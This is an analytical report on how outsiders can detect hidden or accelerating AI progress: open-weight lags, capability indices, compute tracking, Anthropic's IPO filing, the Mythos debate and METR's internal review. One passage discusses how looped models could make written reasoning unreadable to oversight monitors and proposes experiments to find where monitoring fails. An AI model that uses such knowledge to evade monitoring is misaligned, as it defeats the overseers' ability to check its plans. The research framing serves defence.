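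On 20 November, DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online with the full trace visible, the first sign that a rival had the method. On 20 January 2025, it released R1's weights and a paper describing how it had trained the model.

In the paper's central experiment, DeepSeek gave its pretrained V3 model problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and the program rewarded each answer for being correct and for using the required format. The training algorithm then used each answer's reward *r* to compute its advantage, (*r* − the group's mean) / the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right and correctness alone earns 1 point, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers with positive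 advantages more likely. Over thousands of steps, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71%, and it learned to write longer traces and check its own work without seeing any human examples of reasoning.

That version's output mixed languages and was hard to read. For the final R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, ran the reinforcement learning, and used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek then trained on these and about 200,000 other examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

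DeepSeek also reported that it had tried step-by-step graders and tree search, the two techniques outsiders had most often connected with Q*, without success. An outsider who had followed every clue since 2023 could therefore have known the subject, the type of training and the approximate date, and still have been wrong about the mechanism. Later that month, Mark Chen, a senior researcher at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. He did not say which ones, so even now R1's recipe shows how to build such a model but not exactly how OpenAI built o1.

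The method lag was 130 days, and about fourteen months passed between the Q* reports and the published recipe. For most of that time, academics who wanted to study the safety of reasoning models had nothing comparable to study. The lag ended when it did because a rival, DeepSeek, reproduced the result and chose to publish its recipe. If DeepSeek had kept the recipe private, as OpenAI did, outsiders would still have had no recipe even though two companies had built successful reasoning models.

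### Do rivals close the gap?

Cloutier and colleagues are not very worried about secrecy because they think rivals work out and copy each company's advances, which erases its lead. For each of three eras in the history of language models, they measure how long open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, took to match the first leading closed model. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the current era, Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 in 6 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

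The halving is a weak basis for a forecast, because three eras give only two ratios and Cloutier and colleagues chose the models and benchmarks for each era. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that the gap between the best open-weight models and the best models of any kind has grown slightly. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better on its own Epoch Capabilities Index. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index. An earlier Epoch study had found a gap of about three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

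Epoch's four months also depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch recomputed its index many times on resampled benchmark results to estimate the uncertainty in its scores, and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the gap becomes six months. Gaps in particular skills are often longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, reports a lag of 6–7 months for hacking skills and about 7 for visual reasoning about furniture assembly. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found a lag of 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks, down from an earlier 6 to 10. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged that the same open model, GLM-5.2, was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

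These lags are all short enough that a company is unlikely to sell a much better model for years before anyone matches it. Releases have also become more frequent. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average in the current era, compared with every 120 days in the previous era and every 213 in the one before that.

But a company can release models often even if each one is months old. If a model is released 204 days after its first working version, and one comes out every 51 days, the company has four unreleased models at any given time. Customers would see steady progress and might never notice that each model was almost seven months old at release.

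Matching a score is also weak evidence that a rival uses the same method. A company can reach the same score by distilling another model's outputs, by training on problems that closely resemble the test, or by using more computation. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. Staff at SemiAnalysis prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though the open model Kimi K3 may score higher on the firm's own composite.

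With reasoning models, the method spread faster than the performance. DeepSeek published its recipe 4.3 months after o1-preview, when R1 was still 12.1 points behind on Cloutier and colleagues' composite. An updated R1 closed that gap four months later. With the earlier generation, performance spread first. DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched GPT-4o on the same firm's measure in December 2024, although OpenAI had never published the recipe for any of its GPT-4 models.

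The difference matters for safety in Case C. Suppose two models each solve 80% of a set of hard problems. One writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem, while the other writes 2,000 and does most of its thinking in repeated passes through its layers. A table of benchmark results would show them as equal. If a researcher studied the first model because it was open and assumed the second worked the same way, they would be testing an oversight method on the wrong kind of system.

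### How far ahead are the internal models?

The open-weight lag doesn't answer this, because it is measured from a closed model's release and leaves out the time the model had already spent inside the company. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after its staff got it, and another 63 days passed before the release of Fable 5, so the delay before release was about three and a half months. If open models then need four months to catch up, they reach a level that Anthropic's staff had seven and a half months earlier. Epoch acknowledges part of this problem, noting that it can score only models with enough public benchmark results and that leading companies do not always release their best models.

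Few of the published figures for the internal lead are measurements. The 42 days for Mythos Preview is one, because Anthropic gave both dates. The 218 days for GPT-4 is also a measurement, but of how long the finished model went unreleased, not of how far ahead of its rivals it was. Cloutier and colleagues also give 114 days between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5, but they assume that training ended in mid-February. They compare this figure with GPT-4's 218 days to argue that the wait before release has not become longer. The assumption matters little for that narrow point, because training would have had to end more than three months earlier for the wait to be as long as GPT-4's.

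*The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary AI Frontiers published six weeks after OpenAI announced its olympiad result, is often closer to what people have in mind when they worry about secret models. It argues that companies increasingly keep systems to themselves that are considerably ahead of the public ones, and claims that every major model "spends months as an internal model before public release". It gives no dates or data for this general claim, and its main example is the olympiad model, which OpenAI did not plan to release for months. Some outside researchers assume a lead of about six months, which is a plausible guess.

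The measured cases probably make the lead look shorter than it is, because they include only models that companies chose to disclose. A model kept secret for three years is missing from the average until then, and one that a company quietly retires never enters it. Stix and colleagues expect that some of the most advanced systems may only ever be used internally. A leak mentioned in AI Frontiers gives some idea of how many models the public doesn't see. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. Most were probably minor variants or experiments, but the public had no list to compare them with. Outsiders would also know less about Anthropic's three unreleased models from July to October 2026 if the company had not let reviewers in.

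METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) objects to companies developing models in secret and announcing them only on release, because theft or misuse of a model can harm the public before then. It asks companies to publish their policies for deciding when to scale up, disclosing dangerous capabilities and reducing risks from unreleased models, but does not ask them to announce new models immediately. Outsiders could learn from such policies what a company had promised to do with an exceptional model, but not whether it had one.

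### What would make the lead grow

A model may be too expensive to offer widely. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on the Navier–Stokes problem, which would cost $3.9 million at an assumed price of $30 per million tokens. Willison reports that OpenAI said each of its August results cost under $2,000 but did not disclose what it spent on failed attempts. If the best results increasingly come from thousands of copies working together, a company could release the model and still keep a large lead, because few customers could afford to run that many copies. Chips are also limited, so those used to serve customers are not available for research.

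Security gives companies another reason to hold models back. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi describes Mythos as the first model since GPT-2 that its developer initially withheld from the public entirely. This can be true only of models that companies have announced, but it suggests that the practice was rare. It could become common as more models learn to find and exploit software flaws. *The Hidden AI Frontier* says security firms could use the delay to fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tools. *Beware delaying public deployment* considers a stronger version, in which a company never pushes the public frontier and deliberately keeps a large internal lead to help defenders, and warns that this would take discipline. It also raises the opposite view, that if the worst misuse would come from technologies invented by future superintelligent systems, it matters more how well society handles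 the whole transition, and keeping the public behind may make that harder.

The lead would also grow if internal models became much better at AI research. By 2025, Google was already generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI, and *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports that its engineers used an internal coding assistant trained on the company's private data. A company gives up little of its lead by selling rivals a tool that makes research 5% faster. But if the tool makes research twice as fast, delaying its release by six months gives the company six extra months' worth of work. A company that withholds a model because it is expensive or dangerous can still announce it, as Anthropic did with Mythos. If the model is valuable mainly because it speeds up the company's own research, even the announcement helps rivals, who learn that such a speed-up is possible and worth paying for.

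## What can outsiders work out for themselves?

Even when a company announces nothing, outsiders can test the models it sells, estimate how many chips it runs, compare its prices and read its financial accounts. They can also experiment on open models, though the results may not hold for the company's own. Test scores are the most direct evidence of the pace of progress, so most attempts to detect a discontinuity start with them.

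### How an index detects a change of pace

Individual benchmarks are bad for tracking pace because models soon reach the top of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI uses a rescaled version of their method for its Capabilities Index. Each model gets a capability *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is

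σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 2, a model one unit more capable should score 88%. A program looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. It can place two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models connect the tests. The fit ignores dates, so it doesn't force progress to look steady.

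To test how soon this method would detect an acceleration, Ho and colleagues invented histories in which capability suddenly began to rise two, four or eight times as fast. They generated noisy benchmark scores from these histories and estimated capabilities from the scores alone. Then they fitted two straight lines to the estimates for the best models, letting the program choose the date where the lines met. They counted the acceleration as detected if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

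With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all the models sped up. It took longer when only a quarter of them did, which is closer to case B, where the pace doubles at one company. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which was about four times as long at the highest noise level as at the lowest.

The method also raised many false alarms. In histories without acceleration, it found one 38% of the time on average. Suppose an observer thinks there is a one in ten chance that the pace has doubled, and suppose the test never misses a real doubling. In 100 such situations, the observer would get 10 true alarms and about 34 false ones, so an alarm would be right less than a quarter of the time. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, which seems right, but outsiders have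 few ways to investigate.

On real data, they found a break in April 2024, when the frontier's pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio is 1.95, just under the threshold of 2 they had set for their test. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar figure for its own index and, in October 2024, a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI models can complete. The first public reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, five months after the break in the index. Either something else started the acceleration or, more likely, the fit can't date a break to within a few months.

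Outsiders also can't tell from the index what caused an acceleration. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures showed an acceleration, the exception being one that Epoch built from WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark. Two separate trends best described those three measures, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. But companies began using more reinforcement learning, more run-time computation and written reasoning within the same few months, so Epoch could not separate their effects.

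*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that people choose benchmarks partly in response to what current models can do, so Epoch's index and METR's could both show an acceleration in 2024 because of a shared flaw in measurement. This objection is hard for outsiders to test, but it is weaker when one company's progress accelerates relative to its rivals' on the same tests, because a flaw in the tests would probably affect the rivals too.

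In case A, where the strong model is internal, the index shows nothing until the release, when a single point appears above the line. The index may never show anything in case C, where the model's reasoning is unreadable.

### What a growing delay can hide

Ho and colleagues count their two to three months from when outsiders can test the faster-improving models, which a company's staff will have had for longer. The numbers in the following illustration are invented, though 15 points a year is close to the recent pace of Epoch's index.

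Suppose a company's internal pace doubles on 1 January, from 15 to 30 points a year. Its best internal model then rises above the old trend by 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, and is 4 points above it after 3.2 months, in early April. If the public gets each model three months after the staff do, outsiders can first see the 4-point excess in early July.

Even then, a single model 4 points above the trend might not convince anyone. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.5 at 158.2, with an uncertainty range from 155.4 to 165.8, which is much wider than 4 points. Some of the error probably affects all models alike and cancels out in comparisons, but a careful observer would still want two or three releases before claiming a change of pace.

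So far the lag has stayed constant. If it changes, outsiders see the wrong pace. On a given date, the best public model is the one the staff had *L* months earlier. If *L* is itself growing, then

public slope = internal slope × (1 − growth rate of the lag).

Suppose the company holds each model a little longer than the one before, so that the lag grows by half a month every month. The public slope would then be 30 × (1 − 0.5) = 15 points a year, the same as the old pace, and an index would show no change. If the lag grew by a quarter of a month every month, outsiders would see 22.5 points a year, which is 1.5 times the old pace, and a test with a threshold of 2 would miss the acceleration.

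To hide the doubling completely for a year, the company would have to let the lag grow from three months to nine. Its best internal model would then be 22.5 points above its best public one, a lead of a year and a half at the old pace, and case B would have become case A. Competition might not prevent this, because the company's public models would still be improving as fast as before. If its rivals also stayed on the old trend, it would lose no customers. Longer safety tests or a shortage of chips for serving customers would also lengthen the lag, even if the company didn't intend to hide anything.

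A shrinking lag causes the opposite error, a false appearance of acceleration. The lag can't shrink for long before it reaches zero, but it could easily shrink throughout the few months that a detection test covers.

### Counting chips

Data centres are much harder to hide than models. Satellite photographs show the buildings and the cooling equipment, and permits often give the power supply. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a site with 140 megawatts can run roughly 100,000 chips. Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a company uses them at 40% of that speed for 100 days. The total is

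100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Each factor could be wrong. Many chips work about twice as fast when they use less precise numbers, and utilisation varies with the job. But even if every factor were right, outsiders could not tell from the total what the chips had done. The company could have used all of the compute to pretrain one model, or used 10²⁶ FLOP for pretraining and the rest for reinforcement learning. Or it could have trained no new model and used the chips for thousands of small experiments and for AI agents doing research. The building would look the same from above in all three situations, although the last could be the beginning of case B.

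The location of chips doesn't always show who is using them either. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic rents Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, and also uses chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. An outsider who assumed that each data center's owner used all its chips would overestimate SpaceXAI's compute and underestimate Anthropic's.

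Tracking data centres can rule out some surprises. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of Epoch AI's posts, includes a forecast that no data centre will have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. If that is right, no company will surprise outsiders before then by secretly training in one much larger data centre, although it could still connect several sites. Tracking therefore helps somewhat with case A, because it limits how large a hidden model's training run could be. It helps little with case B and not at all with case C, since a new design can run on the same chips.

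Researchers can also estimate training computation from a model's size and the amount of data it was trained on. Pretraining takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, this gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly the figure OpenAI published. Developers of open-weight models often disclose both numbers. The leading closed developers disclose neither, a gap visible in Epoch AI's database.

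| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| Kimi K2.5 (open weights) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark | February to April 2026 | None | – |

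The database contained models released up to May 2026. The only public figure for that year's leading closed models seems to come from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He guessed from Anthropic's total compute that the company had used around 10²⁷ FLOP on Mythos.

The older estimates suggest that compute is an unreliable guide to capability. If they are right, xAI used more than seven times as much computation for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scores 147.4 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scores 150.0. Either OpenAI had much better methods or at least one of the two speculative estimates is badly wrong, and outsiders can't tell which.

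### Anthropic's accounts

In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document an American company must file before selling shares to the public. The filing broke down its spending into audited-style categories, where outsiders had previously had only estimates and leaks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025. It spent $7.33 billion in all of 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026).

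Tom's Hardware divided the half-year figures by use. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion and free access at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of the total, for training, research and internal use. A year earlier the remainder was $1.20 billion, about 52%.

This is the closest thing to a public compute mix for a leading company, and it contains some evidence about incentives. Anthropic reported that customers wanted more than it could supply, and each dollar it spent on serving them brought in nearly seven dollars of revenue. Yet it spent more than twice as much on its own work, so it must expect a lot from its research. In a close reading of the filing, Zvi describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Investors can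 therefore learn from the filing that Anthropic is aiming for the process behind case B, but not how far it has got.

The $5.93 billion combines spending on pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments, data generation and Claude's work for Anthropic's own staff. The total rose about fivefold in a year. Bengio and colleagues give the same growth rate for training compute in the largest models, so ordinary scaling might explain the whole increase.

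Converting dollars into operations does not help much. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that an Nvidia H100, which does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, rents for around $2 an hour. At that price and 40% utilisation, $5.93 billion buys about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is enough for twelve of the 100-day runs in the example above, or four runs the size of Greenblatt's guess for Mythos, but Anthropic may also have done no large run at all. Anthropic uses several kinds of chip under long contracts, so the real total could easily be double or half this.

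Accounts also arrive late. The spending in the S-1 was between four and ten months old when the filing came out. Accounts cover few companies, and OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, so outsiders have no comparable document for it. Accounts could still help with case B over several years if companies kept reporting the research share separately. They would not reveal case A, because the total doesn't show the cost of one exceptional model separately, and they don't describe a model's design.

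### Prices and speed

A larger model needs more computation for each token, so it usually costs more and generates text more slowly. Todd used price to estimate the size of Mythos Preview. Customers paid about five times as much for it, which suggested to him that it was about five times larger.

The S-1 shows how weak that inference can be. Anthropic kept 12 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2025 and 85 cents a year later. If a model costs $1 to serve, a company has to charge $1.14 to keep 12% of its revenue and $6.67 to keep 85%. A change in margin this large could raise the price almost sixfold without any change in the model, so margins alone could produce a fivefold difference in price. The S-1 margins are averages for the whole company, though, and nobody outside Anthropic knows the margin on Mythos.

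Falling prices are just as ambiguous. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, through a mix of lower prices and better efficiency, but it did not say how much came from each. The efficiency share would be useful for case B, because a run of large efficiency gains could be a sign that research was going faster.

Speed might be a better clue for case C. The repeated passes in a looped model take time, so it might write more slowly than other models at the same price. If the number of loops varied with the difficulty of the problem, the time per token might vary too, which a user could measure. However, a company can speed up a slow model by using faster chips or by having each chip serve fewer customers at once. An odd speed would therefore be a reason to ask about the design, but not proof of looping. Neither price nor speed can reveal case A, because nobody outside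 the company can buy the model.

### Was Mythos a jump?

Outsiders had to use these methods in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a chart on which Mythos stood well above the line through the company's earlier models. The chart used Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, which includes about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to notes on the system card in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To measure how much the pace had risen, Anthropic split the trend at an earlier model and divided the slope after the split by the slope before it. The result was 1.86 when it split the trend at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 when it split at Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy to measure a model at Mythos's level precisely.

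Anthropic did not publish the underlying numbers, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values that a statistical consultant read off what it calls a "pretty but hard to read plot".

On Anthropic's index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. The blog post *How good is Mythos?* objects that the index compares Mythos only with Anthropic's own models, so it can't distinguish a faster frontier from one company catching up. The post uses Anthropic's released benchmark results to estimate that Mythos would score about 160.4 on Epoch's public index. That is one month ahead of the trend across all companies, with a range from one month behind to nearly four months ahead. Replacing a flawed coding benchmark and adding several others raised the estimate to 161.5 and the lead to two months.

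Even those two months may partly reflect how the post dates models. It dates the others from their public release, but Mythos from its announcement because it had no public release. Anthropic did not release a model of this class to the public for another two months, and dating Mythos from then would cancel the lead. Memorisation may also have helped Mythos. It scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, but OpenAI had found at least 16.4% of the test's tasks to be defective, so a model that had not memorised answers should score at most about 84%.

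Outsiders disagreed even about hacking, the skill Mythos was best known for. *How good is Mythos?* pooled published results from AISI, Microsoft and a benchmark called CyberGym, and estimated that Mythos was less than a month ahead of the trend, with GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* built an index from about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, and found Mythos about seven months ahead. Both used public data, but the result seems to have depended on which tests they included. Epoch's larger set is probably better evidence of how well Mythos builds attacks.

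Todd considered four explanations for the lead on Anthropic's index. It might be a fluke, perhaps combined with Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not keep repeating. The model might have learned general skills for long tasks, in which case progress on such tasks would keep speeding up. Or AI might already be making Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were improving models three times as fast.

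He thought the last of these unlikely. In an informal survey, Anthropic's staff said that Mythos made them about four times as productive, but Greenblatt estimated that it multiplied labour productivity by only around 1.6. Since research also needs chips, Todd estimated that this would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2. Anthropic's own estimate was below 2. And the staff had built Mythos with the help of earlier, weaker models. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and withheld the details as too sensitive. Claude Opus 4.7, which it announced nine days after Mythos, returned to the earlier trend. This is further evidence against a lasting change of pace, but it is weak because Opus 4.7 was a smaller model.

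Todd favoured the first two explanations, fluke and compute. To choose between them, he needed to know how much compute Anthropic had used for Opus 4.6 and for Mythos, but neither figure was public. A rough calculation shows how much the expected gain depends on them. Ho and colleagues estimate that multiplying the compute by *r*, with the same training recipe, raises capability by about 0.168 × ln *r* on their scale, while the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year. If Mythos was five times larger than Opus 4.6 and Anthropic trained it on the same amount of data, the compute rose fivefold, and the expected gain is 0.27 units, or about six months of normal progress, without any new method. Calculated separately for the three model families behind the estimate, the gain ranges from four to seven months. If Anthropic also used five times as much data, the compute rose 25-fold and the expected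 gain is about a year.

Extra compute could therefore have produced the whole jump, and Anthropic might even have gained less from it than expected. But if the high price came from a high margin, and Mythos was hardly larger than Opus, the jump would suggest a remarkable new method that Anthropic could apply again. Todd concluded that it was too early to know. Later releases could show whether the faster pace continued, but not what caused the jump in April.

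### How much does compute explain?

Published compute figures would have helped in the Mythos debate only if compute predicts capability well. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, to its training compute, release period and developer. They attributed any variation in scores that these three factors could not explain to the individual model.

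They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models of the first and last periods, the score rose from 30% to 85% while compute rose almost 5,000-fold. Over the same time, methods that spread through the whole field helped as much as multiplying compute by 7.5. If this is right, outsiders who count chips can forecast the general level of frontier performance several years ahead, and private methods matter less than the secrecy around them suggests.

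The finding is less useful for judging one new model. Compute dominates the long comparison because it changed so much between 2023 and 2025, but two rival models from the same month may have used similar amounts. Compute, period and developer together leave 39% of the variation in scores unexplained among the 61 larger models from major developers.

Mertens and colleagues find that, within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency get 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. In their equation, that difference is enough for one model to score 50% and another 78% with identical compute. An outsider who knew exactly how much compute a company had used would therefore still often be surprised by the result. Because surprises of that size are normal, one would be weak evidence of a discontinuity.

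Outsiders also can't learn from the study how good the leading companies' private methods are. It estimates that Anthropic is about nine times as efficient as small developers, but the uncertainty is so large that the true advantage could be zero, as it could for OpenAI and xAI. Much of the compute data for these companies is outside guesses. The guess for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, whereas Bengio and colleagues say only that the largest runs up to 2025 had probably passed 10²⁶. When Mertens and colleagues left such guesses out, compute remained the largest factor.

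They also excluded ten reasoning models because they had no data on the computation these models use while answering. Including them weakened the measured link between training compute and progress at the frontier. The link is therefore least certain for the kind of model that companies now build.

For case B, an outsider would want to measure how fast methods improve, separately from compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold. If research went twice as fast, the compute needed would fall sixfold every six months, or 36-fold in a year. That is still within the range, so even yearly estimates of this kind could completely miss a doubling in the speed of research.

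### Open models as stand-ins

Researchers who can't examine a closed model often examine an open one and assume the two are alike. Open-weight models are about four months behind the best public models, so studying them in place of closed models cannot reveal case A. They are also trained with much less compute. Kimi K2.5 was trained with about a ninetieth of the compute that Epoch estimates for Grok 4.

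The scale of experiments matters when researchers try to reconstruct a private method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested known improvements in small experiments and found that the ones that work equally well at every scale account for only a small share of past efficiency gains. It suggests that many improvements help only with a lot of computation, and so benefit the largest companies most.

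Suppose a new method saves no compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, but its advantage grows by about 26% each time the run gets ten times larger. It would cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.6 at 10²² FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁶. A university group that tests only at the smallest size will conclude that the method is useless. One that tests several sizes up to 10²² may notice the advantage growing, but it would have to assume that the trend continues over four more powers of ten. Academics could therefore correctly guess what is speeding up a company in case B, then reject the idea on good experimental evidence.

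Stand-ins are most useful for case C. A research group could take an open model, retrain some of its layers to loop, and measure how much harder it becomes to detect bad plans from the written reasoning. By varying the number of loops, the group could find the point at which monitoring stops working. If OpenAI then disclosed how many of Astra's layers loop and how many times, the group could estimate whether Astra was past that point. Without those two numbers, the group could still develop monitoring methods that work across the whole range of loop counts, but it could not tell whether the leading models already need them.

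## What did a review inside Anthropic see that public data had not shown?

Todd needed figures that Anthropic had not published to decide whether a larger training run or a better method had produced Mythos. METR saw many such figures between August and October 2026. Its report of 5 November is the source of the estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, as in case B. The report also concluded that AI was probably the main reason for the speedup. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can check only part of the argument.

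### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says this took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, only free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. It wanted to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it soon.

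thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes at length the report's list of data, which covers much of what companies normally withhold. METR saw benchmark scores for internal models, training compute in many areas, and past figures for how efficiently Anthropic's methods used compute and data. It also saw headcounts, which gains Anthropic credited to which people, how much code staff produced, how much Anthropic spent on running AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. METR held about 15 interviews as well.

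The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic turned down a small number of requests for data. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected and analyzed data for the project. METR believes that nobody at the company knows more about measuring the acceleration than they do, but it described its pipeline of information as "relatively narrow", according to The Indian Express. If those two researchers had misjudged which records mattered, METR might well have repeated the mistake.

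The most valuable data came from models that outsiders had never used, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, codenames supplied by Anthropic. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. The public therefore heard of Model 4 within about two months of the end of its training, sooner than if it had had to wait for a release, but learned little about it beyond its place on a trend. METR also lists a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released.

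### How much faster?

METR's main conclusion is a judgement by most of the staff on the project that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that the team had some internal disagreements.

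This judgement rests partly on a calculation using AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On this measure, Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the previous two years. The table converts METR's estimates, and one that Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model, into months of progress at the old pace.

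| Estimate | Ratio to the earlier pace | Old-pace progress in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | 20 months |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | 23 months (18–34) |
| METR, with other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 | 13–35 months |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 | 17 months |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3–3) | 24 months (16–36) |

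The third row matters as much as the second. A confidence interval shows how far noise in the data could have moved the result for a given method of analysis. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 shows how far the result moves when METR changes the method. Anthropic would have made almost three years of progress in one year at 2.9, but at 1.1 it would have gained only five weeks, too little to count as a discontinuity.

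### Why public data gave a different answer

In the spring, an analysis of public benchmarks had put Mythos only one or two months ahead of the trend across all companies. METR had access to unreleased models, but it also used a different index, looked mainly at one company and compared the past year with a particular earlier period. Any of these differences could have made the acceleration look larger.

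The unreleased models account for a fairly small part of the measured acceleration. METR's ratio was 1.9, compared with 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that it had added newer models that Anthropic had not launched. A ratio of 1 would mean no acceleration, so the added models account for 0.2 of the 0.9 above that level, or less than a quarter.

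Later models matter more for the shape of the trend, because they help to tell a one-off jump (case A) from a lasting change (case B). As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. In an invented example, the old pace is 15 points a year. In case A, a single model adds an extra 7.5 points in April 2026, while everything else continues as before. In case B, the pace doubles to 30 points a year in October 2025. Both cases show a total gain of 15 points from October 2025 to April 2026, but by October 2026 the gain is 22.5 points in case A and 30 in case B.

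Staff would then see a difference of 7.5 points. Outsiders who get models three months late would still be looking at July's, where the difference is only 3.75 points, which the uncertainty in individual scores could obscure. Models 2, 3 and 4 cover these most informative months, but three models are not many, and two steps in quick succession could look much like a steeper slope.

Outsiders cannot measure how much of the difference comes from Anthropic's index, because they can't run the unreleased models on Epoch's public index. METR also has doubts about AECI. The index focuses on tasks that a program or a language model can grade, such as fixing a bug until the tests pass. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* contrasts these with "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Choosing a research project worth six months of a team's time is one example.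 Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, so models may improve fastest on the skills the index measures.

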